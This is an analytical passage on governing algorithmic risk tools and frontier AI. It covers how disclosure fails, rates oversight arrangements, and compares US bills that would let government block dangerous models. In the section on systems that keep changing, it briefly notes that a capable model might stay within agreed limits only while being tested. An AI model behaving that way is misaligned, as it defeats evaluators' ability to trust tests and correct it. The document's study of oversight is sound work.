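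This argument is strong where the tool outperforms judges, as the New York bail simulation suggested an algorithm could. It fails where judges do better, as they did in Dane County. Officials also tend to make mistakes separately, while a faulty program repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it, which is a reason to require more checks on a program than on an individual official.

A fairer rule would set the same limit on missed threats for both methods. If the limit were 20, and the software missed 40 threats and the officers 60, both would fail. The service could use the software while it worked on improving both. The rule would require the service to measure its officers' mistakes, which it should want to do anyway.

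### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosure would have ended the secrecy that the Loomis warnings addressed, but Rost argues that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable and harder for an overseer to evaluate. Developers' voluntary commitments are also a problem, because the same company writes the safety standards, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed.

Rost rated six ways of governing AI on six questions drawn from political theory. The table covers four of these approaches: American sentencing tools, regulation of AI in medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the UK AI Security Institute, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments.

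| Question | Sentencing tools | FDA | UK institute | Developers' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are decisions justified publicly in terms people could accept? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Must those in charge answer to an independent body? | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Can outsiders correct or stop the system? | Adequate | Strong | Failing | Strained |
| Can the people affected contest decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
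| Does authority lie at the right level? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Would the arrangement survive a failure? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |

Developers' voluntary commitments are rated strained or failing on all six questions, and sentencing tools on three. Rost acknowledges that weak institutions could explain this pattern as well as the idea that more capable AI is harder to govern. The FDA regulates more sophisticated technology than courts do but has the best ratings of the four arrangements, probably because it has legal authority, decades of experience and the power to recall products. Ranking the arrangements by the age of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well as ranking them by the capability of the AI. The pattern also almost disappears if the voluntary commitments are excluded.

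Rost also designed the questions and assigned all the ratings alone, so another analyst might reach different results. The ratings are more useful as a careful description of each arrangement's weaknesses than as evidence of a trend.

Rost may be too optimistic about disclosure for simple tools, because disclosure makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Anyone could read OxRec's formula, and its faults still lasted for years.

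For systems that keep changing, Rost recommends an approach the FDA uses for AI medical devices. A device's maker can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make without a new approval, and any other change requires a fresh review. The Ministry of Justice could make a similar agreement with its model's developer, for example that security fixes need no retesting but a newly trained model does. Rost warns that a capable model might learn to stay within the agreed limits while it is being tested. An outside body would also have to enforce the limits, since a developer that enforces its own limits can change them.

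### Who can stop a tool or a model

As Rost points out, a regulator does not need to understand a system to order it shut down. Regulators can therefore keep this power even when evaluation becomes difficult, though deciding when to use it is harder.

The Dutch probation service could stop using OxRec without anyone else's permission, although it was slow to do so. Its decision covered every use of the tool in Dutch probation. If the service had stopped using a language model, everyone else could still have used it.

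The UK AI Security Institute, which a minister set up in 2023 without legislation, tests frontier models before release only when developers agree to give it access. It cannot demand information, require changes or block a release, and nobody has to tell Parliament if a developer refuses access. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make testing compulsory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. By contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act.

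In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The process was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By October, Conner was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the public did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

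The public now cannot see the rules by which the government reviews the most capable models, just as Loomis could not see how a company had calculated his risk score. The need to keep some details of security tests secret does not justify hiding which models the rules cover.

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to put such a power into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by 4 December 2026.

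| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

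The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which matters for dangers that arise before release. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a developer that releases a new model every four months would release four.

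According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would largely formalise what the administration already does. That could still be an improvement, because developers and the public could then check whether officials had followed the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have no binding standard to cite when it blocked a model, so it would probably have to argue each case from the beginning.

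The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Developers are also trying to influence the result. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

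These proposals target dangerous models, so a federal regulator would have little reason to act if one county's probation office used a safe model badly. That would remain a matter for the county, its courts and laws like the one in Bridges.

The two kinds of decision also differ in timing. A probation service can stop using a tool at any time, guided by evidence from real cases. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a regulator has to decide before release, using only test results, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.
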